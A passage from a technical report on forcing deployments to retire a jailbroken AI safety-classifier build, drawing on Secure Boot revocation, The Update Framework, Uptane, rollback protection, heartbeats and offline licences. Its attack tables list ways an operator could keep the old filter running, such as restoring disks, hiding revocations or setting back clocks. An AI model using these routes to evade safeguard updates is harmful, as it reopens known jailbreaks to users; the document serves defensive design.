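| Exposure the grace period can add | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 days |
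| Ministry finishes installing build 42 | Day 25 | Day 25 |
| Outage at the ministry | None | 11 days without service, then 3 with reduced service |

For the minor jailbreak, the ministry has 13 days to spare. If its staff remove build 41 on day 30 as planned, the deadline doesn't change the exposure. If they forget, build 41 still stops by day 39. The ministry would lose service only if it finished installing build 42 after day 38.

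The critical deadline stops build 41 up to 19 days earlier than the ministry's own schedule would, but it causes a long outage. To avoid the outage, the ministry would have to approve and install build 42 within two days of its signing, instead of 17. The partner cloud finishes installing build 42 on day 11, so at worst it would run at reduced capacity for about a day.

If the developer revoked build 41 as soon as it confirmed the jailbreak, the exposure would end by day 3, but the ministry would have no service until day 22. An outage that long seems acceptable if the jailbreak gives real help with weapons, especially if the ministry can use a weaker model in the meantime. It would not be justified if the jailbreak reveals little more than other public models do.

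Intel's 12-month interval would be much too long for a serious jailbreak. If it applied to build 41, the old filter would remain acceptable until day 373. Intel has better reasons to wait. Some fixes depend on manufacturers and restarts, and the worst TDX flaw disclosed in February requires privileged access to the host, whereas a jailbreak is often just text that anyone with access to the model can copy.

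The deadline also depends on how quickly the key service receives build 41's new status. Intel's reference data typically expires after 30 days, and Intel suggests that platform owners can create a grace period by waiting to load new data until the old data expires. If the ministry's operator did the same with the developer's list of builds, build 41 could appear current for almost a month after the developer signed build 42. To make a two-day deadline work, each list would have to expire within about a day, and the ministry would need a way to get a new one every day.

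## Secure Boot and The Update Framework: preventing a return to old signed builds

Build 41 still carries the developer's valid signature after it is revoked, so a machine that checks only signatures will run any copy someone has kept. Personal computers have had this problem with Secure Boot, a firmware feature that lets a computer start only software with a trusted signature. The Update Framework and Uptane, a version of it for cars and trucks, offer defences. Their designers had ordinary software in mind, so everything here about builds 41 and 42 is an inference.

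### Four years of retiring Windows boot programs

Secure Boot keeps two lists in the firmware, one of certificates and programs it trusts and one of those it must refuse. In January 2022, Microsoft fixed a flaw in the boot manager, the program that starts Windows, but didn't add the flawed versions to the second list. *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit myth confirmed* (WeLiveSecurity, March 2023), from the security company ESET, reported that malware was exploiting this omission on fully updated Windows 11 machines.

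| Date | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | Fixed the flaw |
| May 2023 | Released a block on old boot managers, off by default, and planned to enforce it in early 2024 |
| July 2023 | Simplified the steps for turning it on |
| April 2024 | Offered a broader revocation for testing |
| July 2024 | Encouraged customers to start applying it |
| June 2026 | Had still not set a date for enforcing it |

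Microsoft rolled out the change in stages because a mistake could stop a computer from starting, according to its *Guidance related to Secure Boot Manager changes associated with CVE-2023-24932* (2023). The change also affects recovery drives, USB sticks and servers that start computers over a network. These servers are especially awkward because they can't switch to the new boot manager until every machine they support trusts the new certificate (Ogbuanya, *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers*, 2024).

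Some firmware was also incompatible with the change. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) lists VMware virtual machines that fail to start afterwards and HP computers that need new firmware first. It advises customers to test one device of each type.

The May 2023 block compared version numbers, but Microsoft found several ways around it. Listing every old boot manager by hash would have taken too much space. Firmware typically has about 32 kilobytes for revocations, and Debian's *SBAT.md* records that one incident in 2020 used 10 of them, for 150 hashes and three certificates. Microsoft therefore decided to revoke the 2011 certificate behind all the older boot managers. One entry blocks every one of them, so the order of the steps matters:

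1. Add the new 2023 certificate to the trusted list.
2. Install a boot manager with a signature from the new certificate.
3. Update recovery drives and other startup media.
4. Add the 2011 certificate to the forbidden list.
5. Raise the minimum security version number in the firmware.

Microsoft's update tool won't revoke the old certificate on a machine that doesn't yet trust the new one.

A ministry retiring build 41 would need to follow a similar order. Its equivalents of recovery drives might be saved machine images, a backup data centre and scripts that start extra machines at busy times. Any that still used build 41 after its revocation would fail when the ministry needed them. A key service could copy Microsoft's precaution and refuse to revoke build 41 until every machine had moved to build 42. But an operator could then keep build 41 approved by not updating one machine, so the precaution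 needs a deadline.

An attacker needs administrative or physical access to exploit the Windows flaw, which makes a long delay easier to tolerate. But the operator of a partner or sovereign deployment already has both kinds of access.

### Why a valid signature isn't enough

A signature check has three inputs:

check(build 41, its signature, the developer's public key) = valid

These inputs stay the same when someone finds a jailbreak or the developer releases build 42, so the check returns the same result. To reject build 41, the machine needs another input that changes, such as the minimum acceptable version or the current date.

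A loader can't safely keep that minimum on the operator's disk, because the operator can restore an old copy. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains that even a trusted execution environment that encrypts and checks its disk has this problem, because the operator can restore the old data together with the old information for checking it. Running software can detect the mismatch if it keeps the checking information in protected memory, but a crash clears that memory, and the software then can't tell whether the disk was rolled back.

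Their example is a program that blocks an account after ten wrong PINs. Each time an attacker restores an earlier copy of the disk, the count resets and the attacker can keep guessing.

### Detecting a rollback and recovering from one

Chu and colleagues distinguish two levels of protection. A rollback-detecting program always detects a rollback attack and never runs on old data, but it may be unable to continue, so an attacker can still cause an outage. A rollback-resistant program also recovers to a state it could have reached after an ordinary crash.

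The Rollbaccine system recovers by copying disk writes to other machines that also run trusted execution environments. To survive f failures, it keeps each write on at least f + 1 machines, including the original. After a crash, the restarted machine finds the most up-to-date copy and uses it to repair its disk. With one backup, this slowed most tested workloads by at most 19%, but throughput on a mail-server test fell by 71%.

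A restarted machine must also get a new identity from the user or an outside service. Otherwise an attacker could pretend that a machine had crashed, start a replacement, and choose which of the two users connect to. In the ministry's case, the supposedly crashed machine could still be running build 41.

Recovery assumes that no more than f machines fail. If an operator controlled all the machines and rolled them all back, Rollbaccine would still detect this and would not run, but it couldn't recover. Chu and colleagues expect cloud providers to avoid such attacks because customers could take action against them. That is less reassuring if the ministry, as the customer, also prefers the old filter and doesn't want to complain.

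Detecting a return to an old safety classifier is enough to keep the jailbreak closed, but the ministry also needs a way to recover if it is to keep a working model. If only the minimum version number needs protection, copying whole disks would be excessive. That number can be stored in hardware or by another organization.

### A counter that only rises

The first option is a counter that the machine can raise but not lower. If c is the counter and v is the build's security version number, the machine would do the following when it starts:

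1. Refuse the build if v < c.
2. Otherwise, start it and confirm that it works.
3. Raise c to the new minimum if the developer has signed an instruction to do so.

The ministry has to test build 42 before raising the counter c to 42. If it raised c first and then found that build 42 crashed, it could run neither that build nor the older one.

The new Windows boot manager compares its own version with a number in the firmware and does not run if its version is lower. Linux boot programs use a similar system, described on the blog mjg59, in which one minimum number replaces a long list of hashes. However, Burmashev (2024), in *SBAT revocation mechanism and managing it in Linux distributions*, notes that some vendors' updates in 2024 caused failures on computers with two operating systems.

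The check can only block a build that contains it. Boot managers released before the feature existed don't contain the check, so Microsoft also has to revoke their certificate. Similarly, if build 41 had no check, adding one to build 42 wouldn't stop anyone from reinstalling build 41. The developer should therefore put the check in a separate loader that the operator can't replace without losing access to the model's key.

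The machine's owner may also be able to undo the protection. Microsoft's revocation survives reformatting the disk, but the owner can turn off Secure Boot or reset its lists to the factory settings. This helps someone repair a home computer, but in a sovereign deployment it could let the operator return to build 41. The operator could also buy a new machine whose counter had never reached 42.

A counter that can't be lowered creates another risk if someone steals the signing keys. The thief could sign a false build with a very high version number and get the machine to raise its counter to match. The machine would then reject the developer's later builds as too old. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack. Its software can recover by deleting the affected records after the developer replaces certain keys, but a hardware counter can't be reset this way. Raising the counter should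 therefore require more signatures than an ordinary release.

### A minimum kept elsewhere

If the key service holds the minimum version, restoring a machine's disk doesn't change it, and a new machine has to meet it too.

The key service also keeps its policy on a disk, though, and if it runs on the ministry's premises, as in NVIDIA's design, its administrator could restore last month's policy, in which the minimum was still 41. To prevent this, several organizations could each keep a copy of the developer's signed minimum, and the key service could use the highest one it received. A dishonest organization could withhold the latest minimum but couldn't invent a higher one, because it couldn't forge the developer's signature.

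The key service would then need to reach only one honest organization with an up-to-date copy. An operator who controlled the key service's network might block access to all of them, so the old approval has to expire when no new one arrives.

### The Update Framework's four roles

The Update Framework is built on the principle that "trust should expire if it is not renewed". It also divides the power to approve software among four roles, each with its own keys. They sign small files of metadata, meaning information about the software:

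| Role | What it signs | Use for safeguard builds | What a thief with enough of its keys could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys and number of signatures each role needs | Decides who may approve builds | Take over the other roles |
| Targets | Hashes and sizes of approved files | Approves build 42 | Approve a false build, if the other metadata leads machines to it |
| Snapshot | Version numbers of all the targets files | Keeps approvals for different parts together | Combine old and new approvals, with the timestamp key's help |
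| Timestamp | Hash and version of the latest snapshot | Confirms regularly which snapshot is current | Make an old snapshot look current until it expires |

The timestamp key has to be online because an automated process uses it often. The specification recommends keeping the other three roles' keys offline, for example in special-purpose hardware. Someone who breaks into the online server can then delay updates but can't approve a classifier that blocks nothing.

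The targets role can also delegate its authority. For example, a developer could let its biology team approve only biology filters, and later withdraw that permission by signing new metadata that omits it.

### Threshold signatures and who holds the keys

Each role can have several keys and require signatures from a minimum number of different keys, called the threshold. With five keys and a threshold of three, any three holders can sign, and one stolen key isn't enough.

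Suppose each key has an independent probability p of being stolen. The probability that a thief gets at least k of n keys is

P = Σ from i = k to n of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i keys from n. If p is 5%, the thief has a 5% chance of success when one key is enough. Requiring two keys out of three cuts this to about 0.7%, and requiring three out of five cuts it to about 0.1%.

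These figures are much too optimistic if the keys aren't independent. Five keys in one safe can be stolen in one burglary, and a government could order all of a company's employees to sign. The developer could reduce that risk by giving some keys to another organization.

Suppose the developer holds three keys, the ministry holds two, and approving a build takes four signatures, so neither can approve one alone. If revoking build 41 also takes four signatures, the ministry can keep a known jailbreak open by not signing. It might be better to require both parties to approve a new build but let the developer alone raise the minimum version.

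Replacing root keys requires signatures from both the old keys and the new ones. If the old threshold is two and the new one is three, the new root file needs at least two signatures from the old keys and three from the new ones. A machine that has been off for a year can fetch each root file in order and verify every key change. If someone steals enough root keys to meet the threshold, the developer has to distribute new ones through another channel, and according to the specification, recovering safely is nearly impossible.

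### What a machine checks before installing build 42

A machine that uses The Update Framework goes through these steps, checking signatures against the required threshold at each stage:

1. It records the time, fetches any newer root files one version at a time, and checks that the latest hasn't expired.
2. It fetches the timestamp file and rejects it if it has expired or has a lower version than the saved one.
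3. It fetches the snapshot, checks that it matches the timestamp file and hasn't expired, and confirms that no targets file has disappeared or gone back to a lower version.
4. It fetches the targets file and checks its version against the snapshot, along with its expiry date.
5. It downloads build 42 and checks its size and hash.

The version comparisons stop a downgrade attack in which an attacker presents old metadata to a machine that has already saved newer metadata, but they don't compare the builds themselves. If the current targets file still approves both builds during the changeover, a machine could install build 41 without failing any check. To prevent that, the developer must publish a new targets file that leaves out build 41.

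The comparisons also depend on the saved copies. One client library documented on docs.rs keeps them in a directory on the machine's disk. The operator of an attested machine could restore that directory to an earlier state. The restored files would match one another, but a timestamp file from last month that was valid for only a day would fail the expiry check.

Expiry also limits a freeze attack. An operator who hides build 42 can keep sending the machine the last timestamp file from before its release, but only until that file expires. The operator could also hide a new root file, for example so that the machine keeps accepting a stolen key the developer has replaced. That works only until the latest root file the machine can get expires.

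This requires a trustworthy clock. Chu and colleagues point out that protecting the disk doesn't help a program that gets the wrong time from its host. Uptane requires vehicles to have a secure source of time. A machine running the model could send a nonce to an outside time service, which would sign it together with the current time.

When metadata expires, The Update Framework stops the update and reports a possible freeze attack. It doesn't shut down software that is already running, and whoever uses the framework must decide whether to do that. For a safety classifier, the key service would need an extra rule that withholds the model's key from any machine without current metadata.

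Secure Boot shows what can happen without such a rule. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), computers that have only the 2011 certificates will keep starting after those expire but can no longer receive new revocations. Maldonado's *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (2026) reports that all four certificates had expired by late October. The expiry therefore leaves old boot managers usable and makes them harder to revoke.

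Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls frequent renewals, or "heartbeats", by far the most controversial part of the framework because they address a fairly narrow threat. That threat is broader when the operator controls the network and has a reason to avoid the update. But with frequent renewal, an outage at the developer could shut down a ministry's deployment even when nothing is wrong with its filter. A validity period of several days would reduce that risk but let a freeze attack last longer.

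Finally, the snapshot role prevents mix-and-match attacks, in which someone combines pieces that the developer never released together. Suppose one team approves the classifier's weights and another approves its thresholds. An operator could try to pair build 42's weights with the permissive thresholds from build 41. The snapshot lists the current version of each team's metadata, so the machine would reject the older threshold approval. The snapshot wouldn't help if one current targets file still approved both threshold files, so the developer would also need a signed manifest for each complete bundle.

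### How Uptane splits approval

Uptane has two separate sources of approval. The Image repository holds the available software and its signed metadata. People mostly control it, and it changes fairly rarely. The Director repository is automated. It keeps an inventory of each vehicle's computers and selects the software each computer should install.

A vehicle's main computer installs an update only if the two repositories' descriptions of it match, including the size and hash. The descriptions can also include a release counter, which the manufacturer raises with every new version. If an attacker takes over the Director and orders an older version, the vehicle can still reject it because its counter is lower than the installed version's. Uptane's designers assume that an attacker may control either repository but not both.

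In a partner deployment, the developer could run the Image repository and the partner could run the Director. The developer would decide which builds were acceptable, and the partner would decide when each machine installed one. The partner could test build 42 on ten machines before updating the rest, but it couldn't alter the filter or return a machine to build 41. Someone who stole the developer's keys couldn't push a false build onto the partner's machines without the partner's agreement.

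Some smaller computers in vehicles check only the Director's instructions because they lack the capacity to check more. Servers have that capacity and should use it, because otherwise the partner alone would decide which filter they ran.

Matching approvals also don't force anyone to update. If the Director never orders build 42, the counter on a machine running build 41 doesn't fall, and there is no mismatch to report. The developer can remove build 41 from the Image repository, but that only prevents new installations.

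The developer also needs to know which build each machine is running. Uptane vehicles send the Director signed reports of their installed software, each with a nonce or counter. But *ASSURED* (Asokan, Nyman and colleagues, 2018) points out that neither Uptane nor The Update Framework verifies that a device has properly installed an update. It adds a local controller that authorizes updates and receives attested proof of installation. The partner would naturally be that controller, but the proof should also go to the developer's verifier, since the partner may be delaying the update.

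### An operator who prefers build 41

Suppose build 42 fixes a critical jailbreak but also blocks more ordinary work, and the ministry's operator wants to keep build 41. The developer signs build 42 on day 8 and raises the minimum version to 42 on day 10. The operator controls the machines, disks and network, but not the developer's keys or the key service. Each machine has a lease, a permission to run that lapses unless the key service renews it.

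| What the operator tries | Which check stops it |
|---|---|
| Never installing build 42 | The lease renewal, because the attested version is below the minimum |
| Installing build 42, then going back to build 41 | The machine's counter at startup, and the key service |
| Restoring an old disk first | A counter in hardware, and the key service |
| Starting build 41 on a new machine | The key service, even if the new machine's counter is low |
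| Hiding the new minimum from the key service | The expiry date on the old signed minimum |
| Setting back a machine's clock | The key service, if it uses an outside source of time |
| Combining build 42 with build 41's thresholds | The signed manifest, which the measured loader checks |
| Leaving build 41 running without a restart | The end of the lease |

Most of these checks depend on the key service, so the arrangement is much weaker if the operator runs that service. The checks would also fail if the live policy kept build 41's measurements as rollback values.

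The expiry dates and leases can add up. Suppose the developer raises the minimum at time t, each signed minimum is valid for a period L, and each lease lasts for a period R. The key service may have received the old minimum just before t. If the operator blocks the new one, the key service can keep using the old one until t + L. A machine that renews its lease just before then can keep running build 41 until

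t + L + R

With L and R both set to one day, build 41 could therefore answer requests until day 12. If the key service ended every lease by the time its signed minimum expired, the limit would be t + L, or day 11. Without an outside connection, both limits require someone to bring in new signed metadata regularly.

None of the defences can stop the operator from refusing to install build 42, cutting the network or switching off the machines. The ministry would then lose the model, but users couldn't reach it through the old filter. The developer's key service also can't stop the operator from moving the ministry's work to another company's model with weaker safeguards.

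If the complaint about build 42 is justified, the developer can release a build 43 that keeps the jailbreak repair but blocks fewer harmless requests. This is safer than approving build 41 again. Because 43 is above the minimum, the ministry can install it without lowering the counter or making an exception. The developer would still have to test the old jailbreak against build 43 before signing it.

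## Gemini on customer premises: connected machines and air-gapped ones

Google sells its Gemini models for use in customers' own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud. Machines in the connected version stay in contact with Google and shut down if they lose contact for long. The air-gapped version has no link to Google or the internet, so an old filter has to be retired some other way. Google announced both in April 2025, in Shirodkar's *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that Gemini became generally available on the air-gapped version that August, while the connected version was in preview.

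### Thirty minutes without a heartbeat

For the connected version, the customer buys a machine that Google has certified, such as a Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 graphics chips, and a Google technician visits to install the software. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, Google supplies, deploys and manages the software, while the customer maintains the hardware. Gemini runs in confidential virtual machines, which run inside a trusted execution environment. The customer's staff send requests over the local network, and their data stays on site.

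The machine still needs a constant internet connection for attestation. Google Cloud describes a heartbeat between each deployment and Google. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns, so an operator who disconnects the machine to avoid an update can keep running it for only about half an hour.

The heartbeat works like a lease, and Google could use it to enforce a minimum safeguard build:

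1. The classifier and its settings run inside the attested environment, so the attestation report covers them.
2. With each heartbeat, the machine sends a fresh report that includes the number of its safeguard build.
3. Google's server compares that number with the current minimum. If the build passes, the server returns a signed renewal that lasts 30 minutes.
4. The machine stops answering requests when its last renewal runs out.

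Google would retire build 41 by raising the minimum to 42 on its own server. Every machine still running build 41 would then fail its next renewal. Without the comparison in the third step, the heartbeat would show only that the connection worked, and build 41 could run for as long as the connection lasted.

Google's documents don't say that the heartbeat does this. Google Cloud says attestation protects the integrity of the virtual machines and the software environment around them, without mentioning safety filters or a minimum build. The shutdown rule covers a lost connection, but Google doesn't say what happens to a connected machine with out-of-date software.

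Google may not need to refuse old builds, because it manages the software and can replace them itself. Google promises "zero-touch" updates in its launch post, but the public record doesn't show how often it changes the filters. In mid-2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) still had only one entry, for the September 2025 public preview, even though *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) had announced newer models for connected customers in April.

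### Who updates an air-gapped site

The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies. Its customers include defence and intelligence agencies, and it is authorized for Secret and Top Secret work in the United States. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash became generally available on it in October.

Some customers run the air-gapped platform themselves, but Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* allow them to use Gemini only as a service that Google operates. They can send requests to the model but may not download any part of it. Unlike the operator in the earlier example who prefers the old filter, the operator here is accountable to the developer.

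According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, someone downloads new software on a connected computer, copies it to a portable drive, carries the drive to the site and verifies a checksum. A checksum doesn't show whether the release is the latest.

The service terms and Google Cloud's *Software support and deprecation policy* set these time limits:

| What the rule covers | Time allowed |
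|---|---|
| Any new release, where the customer operates the platform | 30 days from Google's notice |
| A new feature or minor version | 60 days from publication, 120 at the latest |
| A patch | "As soon as possible" |
| Support for each minor version | One year from publication |
| Notice before Google stops maintaining software | One year, except for serious security risks and legal reasons |

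The 30-day rule doesn't apply to Gemini sites, because Google operates them. Build 42 would have no fixed deadline if it came in a patch, and could wait up to 120 days if it came in a minor version. Operators can skip patches but must install every minor version in order, so a site that had fallen behind might need several upgrades before it got build 42.

The customer can also delay updates, because its administrators provide the maintenance windows in which the operators work. Only the operators can see the platform's release number, so if build 41 were part of a platform release, a ministry might have to ask Google whether that build was still installed.

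Releases come every month or two. Google announced version 1.15.2 of the platform on January 26 (Google Cloud, 2026) and version 1.15.3 on March 19 (Google Cloud, 2026), 52 days later. A filter repair that just missed the January release could have waited over seven weeks before anyone copied it to a drive. Google also issues hotfixes, which would suit an urgent repair better.

As in the example with two release lines, a higher version number here doesn't always mean newer software. On February 3, Google Cloud (2026) patched an older line of the platform with version 1.13.15, which contained a January 7 image of the operating system. The newer line didn't get that image until March 19. For 44 days, the older line had the more recent operating system, but a rule requiring version 1.15 or later would have rejected it.

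### What is public about the filters

The service terms don't list the air-gapped service's safety filters or require Google to keep them current. Under the terms, a customer can disable or modify the filters, or instruct Google to do so, if the service permits it. The customer is then solely responsible for the output.

Google has published more about its public cloud. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes a separate layer of protection against child sexual abuse material and copying of copyrighted text, plus content filters that customers can configure. It also warns that motivated attackers may still succeed with jailbreaks. Google hasn't said whether air-gapped sites get the same filters.

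If customers can change the filters, the developer would have to check each machine's settings as well as its build number, and record any exception it had agreed with the customer.

### Cirrascale's appliance

Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, sells access to Gemini on a single machine, which can be connected or fully air-gapped (Cirrascale, 2026). According to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), the machine is a Google-certified Dell server with eight NVIDIA chips, and either Cirrascale or the customer owns it.

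Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that the model exists only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Tampering shuts the machine down and leaves a marker in it, and it then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

To load a new version of Gemini, the appliance connects briefly to Google over a private line. For customers who can't allow even that, Cirrascale erases the old server and replaces it with one that holds the new model. Driggers didn't discuss filter updates. If they arrive the same way, replacing the server would remove build 41 along with the machine running it, but it would be a slow and expensive way to make a small change such as lowering a threshold from 0.5 to 0.4.

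Driggers also doesn't say how a disconnected appliance gets its model back after a power cut. If it has to contact Google, Google can refuse build 41 at every restart. If it reloads an encrypted copy kept on site, the old filter could return along with the model. The 30-minute heartbeat can't work without a connection, so the air-gapped form must replace it or do without it.

### Why a disconnected machine can't detect a revocation

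Two identical machines at disconnected sites might both be running build 41. The operator at the first site has thrown away a revocation notice from the developer, while the developer never sent one to the second site. Because both machines have the same software and have received the same data, they must either both keep running or both stop.

Cryptography can't solve this problem. A signature lets a machine verify a revocation notice that arrives, but if none arrives, the machine can't detect whether the developer never wrote one or the operator hid it. The designer can only choose how long a machine may run without outside contact, and a revoked build can keep running for that long. A ministry that wants to run for six months without contact has to accept that an old filter could stay in use for six months too.

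This period could be very long on a service Google is planning. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says Google intends to offer Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, which local partners mainly run. The local operator can run the system for up to 12 months without a connection to Google, and can block updates in extreme cases. Google has given no launch date. Unless Gemini came with a shorter limit, an operator there could keep build 41 for a year.

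The developer can still telephone the ministry about a disconnected site, and an official can switch the machines off within the hour. If the operator is honest, this is quicker than waiting for a licence to expire. Expiry matters when the operator ignores the call or nobody can get through.

### A design for offline licences

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes in detail how a disconnected machine could depend on permission that expires. The design is meant to make smuggled AI chips useless and stop unapproved training of dangerous models. A regulator would sign small licence files, each containing one chip's identifying number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic time steps of a chip's operation.

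1. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware and that the version is not below a stored minimum.
2. It looks for a licence made out to its own device number. The licence number must be higher than any it has used before, and the regulator's signature must be valid.
3. It permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

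Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use them up in 7.7 days, and a 30-day licence for that chip would need about 3.9 × 10¹⁵.

The stored minimum in the first step is a version ratchet, a rising counter like the one the new Windows boot manager checks. It stops the owner from escaping licensing by reinstalling signed firmware from before the scheme began. But Petrie warns that a chip that never gets a security patch could keep running flawed firmware indefinitely.

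For safeguard builds, the developer could close that gap by adding a minimum build to every licence. After revoking build 41, it would issue only licences that require build 42 or later. A machine that accepted one would raise its ratchet to 42 and could never return to build 41. An operator that refused the new licences could run build 41 only until its old ones were used up.

Petrie presents a design, not a working system, and acknowledges that physical attacks on the chip could defeat it. NVIDIA's public description of its H100 suggests that the chip already has rollback protection, but outsiders can't tell from it how much secure memory is free for recording licences.

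That memory limits how short the licences can be. Petrie suggests recording old licences in fuses that the chip can burn only once, and guesses that tens or hundreds of bits might be free. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would last more than eight years with 30-day licences but only 100 days with daily ones. Alternatively, the chip could create a request containing random data each time it started, and wait for a signed reply. This needs no record of old licences, but someone has to carry each request out of the site and bring the reply back.

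### A clock or an allowance

A licence can expire on a date or after a certain amount of use. An expiry date requires a clock that the operator can't set back, such as one with its own battery inside tamper-resistant hardware. A use limit measured in chip cycles doesn't need such a clock, because the chip can count its own cycles.

But the allowance limits only how long the machine runs, not when. An operator could save an unused licence and start build 41 with it a year later. Petrie calls this stockpiling and suggests that regulators demand attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. A licence with an expiry date would lapse even if unused. Licences could also have both an expiry date and a cycle allowance, so that an operator who froze the clock would still run out of cycles.

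Power cuts also cause problems, because in the simplest version of the design a chip loses the unused part of its licence when it switches off. A ministry that lost power on the second day of a month-long licence would need a new one immediately. It would therefore want spare licences on site, and each spare that permits build 41 extends how long that build could keep running.

Licences can arrive with the software. A regular delivery could contain build 42, the next licences and an updated list of revoked builds, all signed by the developer. The machine would check the signatures, so the courier could lose or delay the files but couldn't alter them undetected. Petrie suggests that the owner of air-gapped chips order more licences by collecting the device numbers and sending them in, most simply by email.

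### How long build 41 can last

The worst case is an operator who wants to keep build 41 and receives a renewal just before the developer revokes it. From the moment of revocation, the build can survive for at most

- R, with a lease of length R
- (k + 1) × N, with a licence of length N and k unused spares
- D + M, with deliveries D days apart and licences that last until the next delivery plus a margin M for a late courier

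The table applies these to the hypothetical timetable for a critical jailbreak, in which the developer revokes build 41 on day 10. A quarter has at most 92 days.

| Arrangement | Longest survival after revocation | Last possible day |
|---|---|---|
| 30-minute lease that checks the build | 30 minutes | Day 10 |
| 30-day licence, no spares | 30 days | Day 40 |
| 30-day licence, two spares | 90 days | Day 100 |
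| Quarterly delivery, licences last until the next one | 92 days | Day 102 |
| Quarterly delivery, with a 14-day margin | 106 days | Day 116 |
| Quarterly delivery, no expiring licence | No limit | None |

The last row covers a site where the machine stops only if the operator installs what arrives. If the operator is honest, a revocation issued at a random time would take an average of 46 days to arrive with the next quarterly delivery, and the developer could shorten that by sending a special courier.

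Short licences can leave a customer without a model when deliveries are rare. Suppose the quarterly courier left on day 8, just before the developer signed build 42. The ministry's last licence for build 41 runs out on day 40 at the latest. Build 42 arrives on day 100, and the ministry's usual 14 days of approval and three days of rollout bring it into service on day 117. The ministry would have no model for 77 days.

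If a special courier brought build 42 on day 10 instead, it would be running by day 27 and there would be no outage. A 30-day licence is therefore practical only if the contract provides for emergency deliveries and the ministry agrees in advance to let the courier in.

### What a lapse costs

Google's terms for the air-gapped service forbid clinical use of its generative models but allow administrative work such as scheduling. A hospital that relied on Gemini to plan its operating theatres would still be in trouble if its licence lapsed overnight. A ministry's licence might lapse during a war or natural disaster, when couriers can't get through and staff most need the model.

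Even a short internet outage can stop the connected version. If a construction crew cuts the cable and the connection is down for four hours, the model is off for about three and a half of them, although the machine is working and all the data is on site. Someone could cut the cable deliberately to disable the ministry's AI. A second line would help with a cut cable, but not with a fault at Google's end. The customer also needs its own subscription to Intel's certificate service, so problems with that service could presumably interrupt attestation too.

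The connection also lets whoever controls Google's end shut off the deployment, which some governments reject on political grounds. With offline licences, the developer can still cut the ministry off by refusing to renew, but the ministry gets up to a month to negotiate or find another model. Build 41 can also stay in use for up to a month.

Petrie would not let chip makers decide on licences, because they might grant them too readily to avoid bad publicity. A developer has a similar reason to keep renewing a paying customer's licence for a broken filter. Petrie also suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence. This would protect against a stolen key but slow renewals, and a regulator that refused to sign could help shut down a hospital's system.

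Half an hour of tolerance may be reasonable for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but it is hard to justify for one that schedules operating theatres. A site that does both kinds of work could run two models and let only the stronger one expire, so that routine work continues during a lapse.

The developer can also reduce accidental lapses by issuing a 30-day licence every 15 days, with each new licence replacing the old one instead of adding to it. The courier can then be two weeks late before anything stops, and build 41 can still run for at most 30 days after the developer revokes it. This schedule requires twice as many deliveries.

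## Private inference at Apple, Meta and OpenAI: publishing every build

Outsiders can't tell which filter an air-gapped Gemini site is running, or whether one customer has received a different filter from everyone else. Apple and Meta are much more open about their private inference services, which run AI models on people's data without letting the company see that data. Each company can change its software as often as it likes, but has to enter every build in a public log. A user's phone sends data only to machines whose attested build is in the log.

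The log is append-only, meaning the company can add entries but isn't supposed to change or delete old ones. Apple and Meta designed these systems to protect privacy, so the comparisons with builds 41 and 42 are inferences.

### Apple's phones check the log

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too complex for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how a new build becomes acceptable:

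1. Apple signs a list of the code that may run on a particular server. The server's security chip loads the list, and nobody can change it while the server is running.
2. Apple publishes the code's measurements in the log.
3. When a user makes a request, the phone compares the attested measurements of several servers with the log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it.

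Apple promises to release every production build for inspection within 90 days of logging it, or when a relevant update comes out, whichever is sooner. Researchers can run the software on a simulated server. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for finding flaws.

In 2026, Apple extended the service to Google Cloud, its first use of another company's data centres, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. InfoQ (2026) reports that the rollout began as a preview over the summer. The arrangement with Google is much like a partner deployment. Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers* reports that Apple still controls the software and keeps an append-only list of the Google machines involved, and that Apple's devices trust only builds Apple has approved. Google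 could switch those machines off, but it couldn't get an iPhone to accept a build of its own.

Apple's 2024 overview covers how a release gets into the log. Old entries stay in the log, so a phone that checked only whether a build was listed would keep accepting build 41 after build 42 came out. Retiring old builds requires a separate rule, and Meta has described its own in detail.

### Meta has another company keep the log

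Meta's Private Processing summarizes unread WhatsApp messages and suggests wording for new ones. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the log. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes what happens to a new build:

1. Meta archives the build and sends its hash to Cloudflare.
2. Cloudflare adds the hash to the log and signs it, with a timestamp and a sequence number.
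3. Meta starts new machines with the build, directs new traffic to them and shuts down the old ones.
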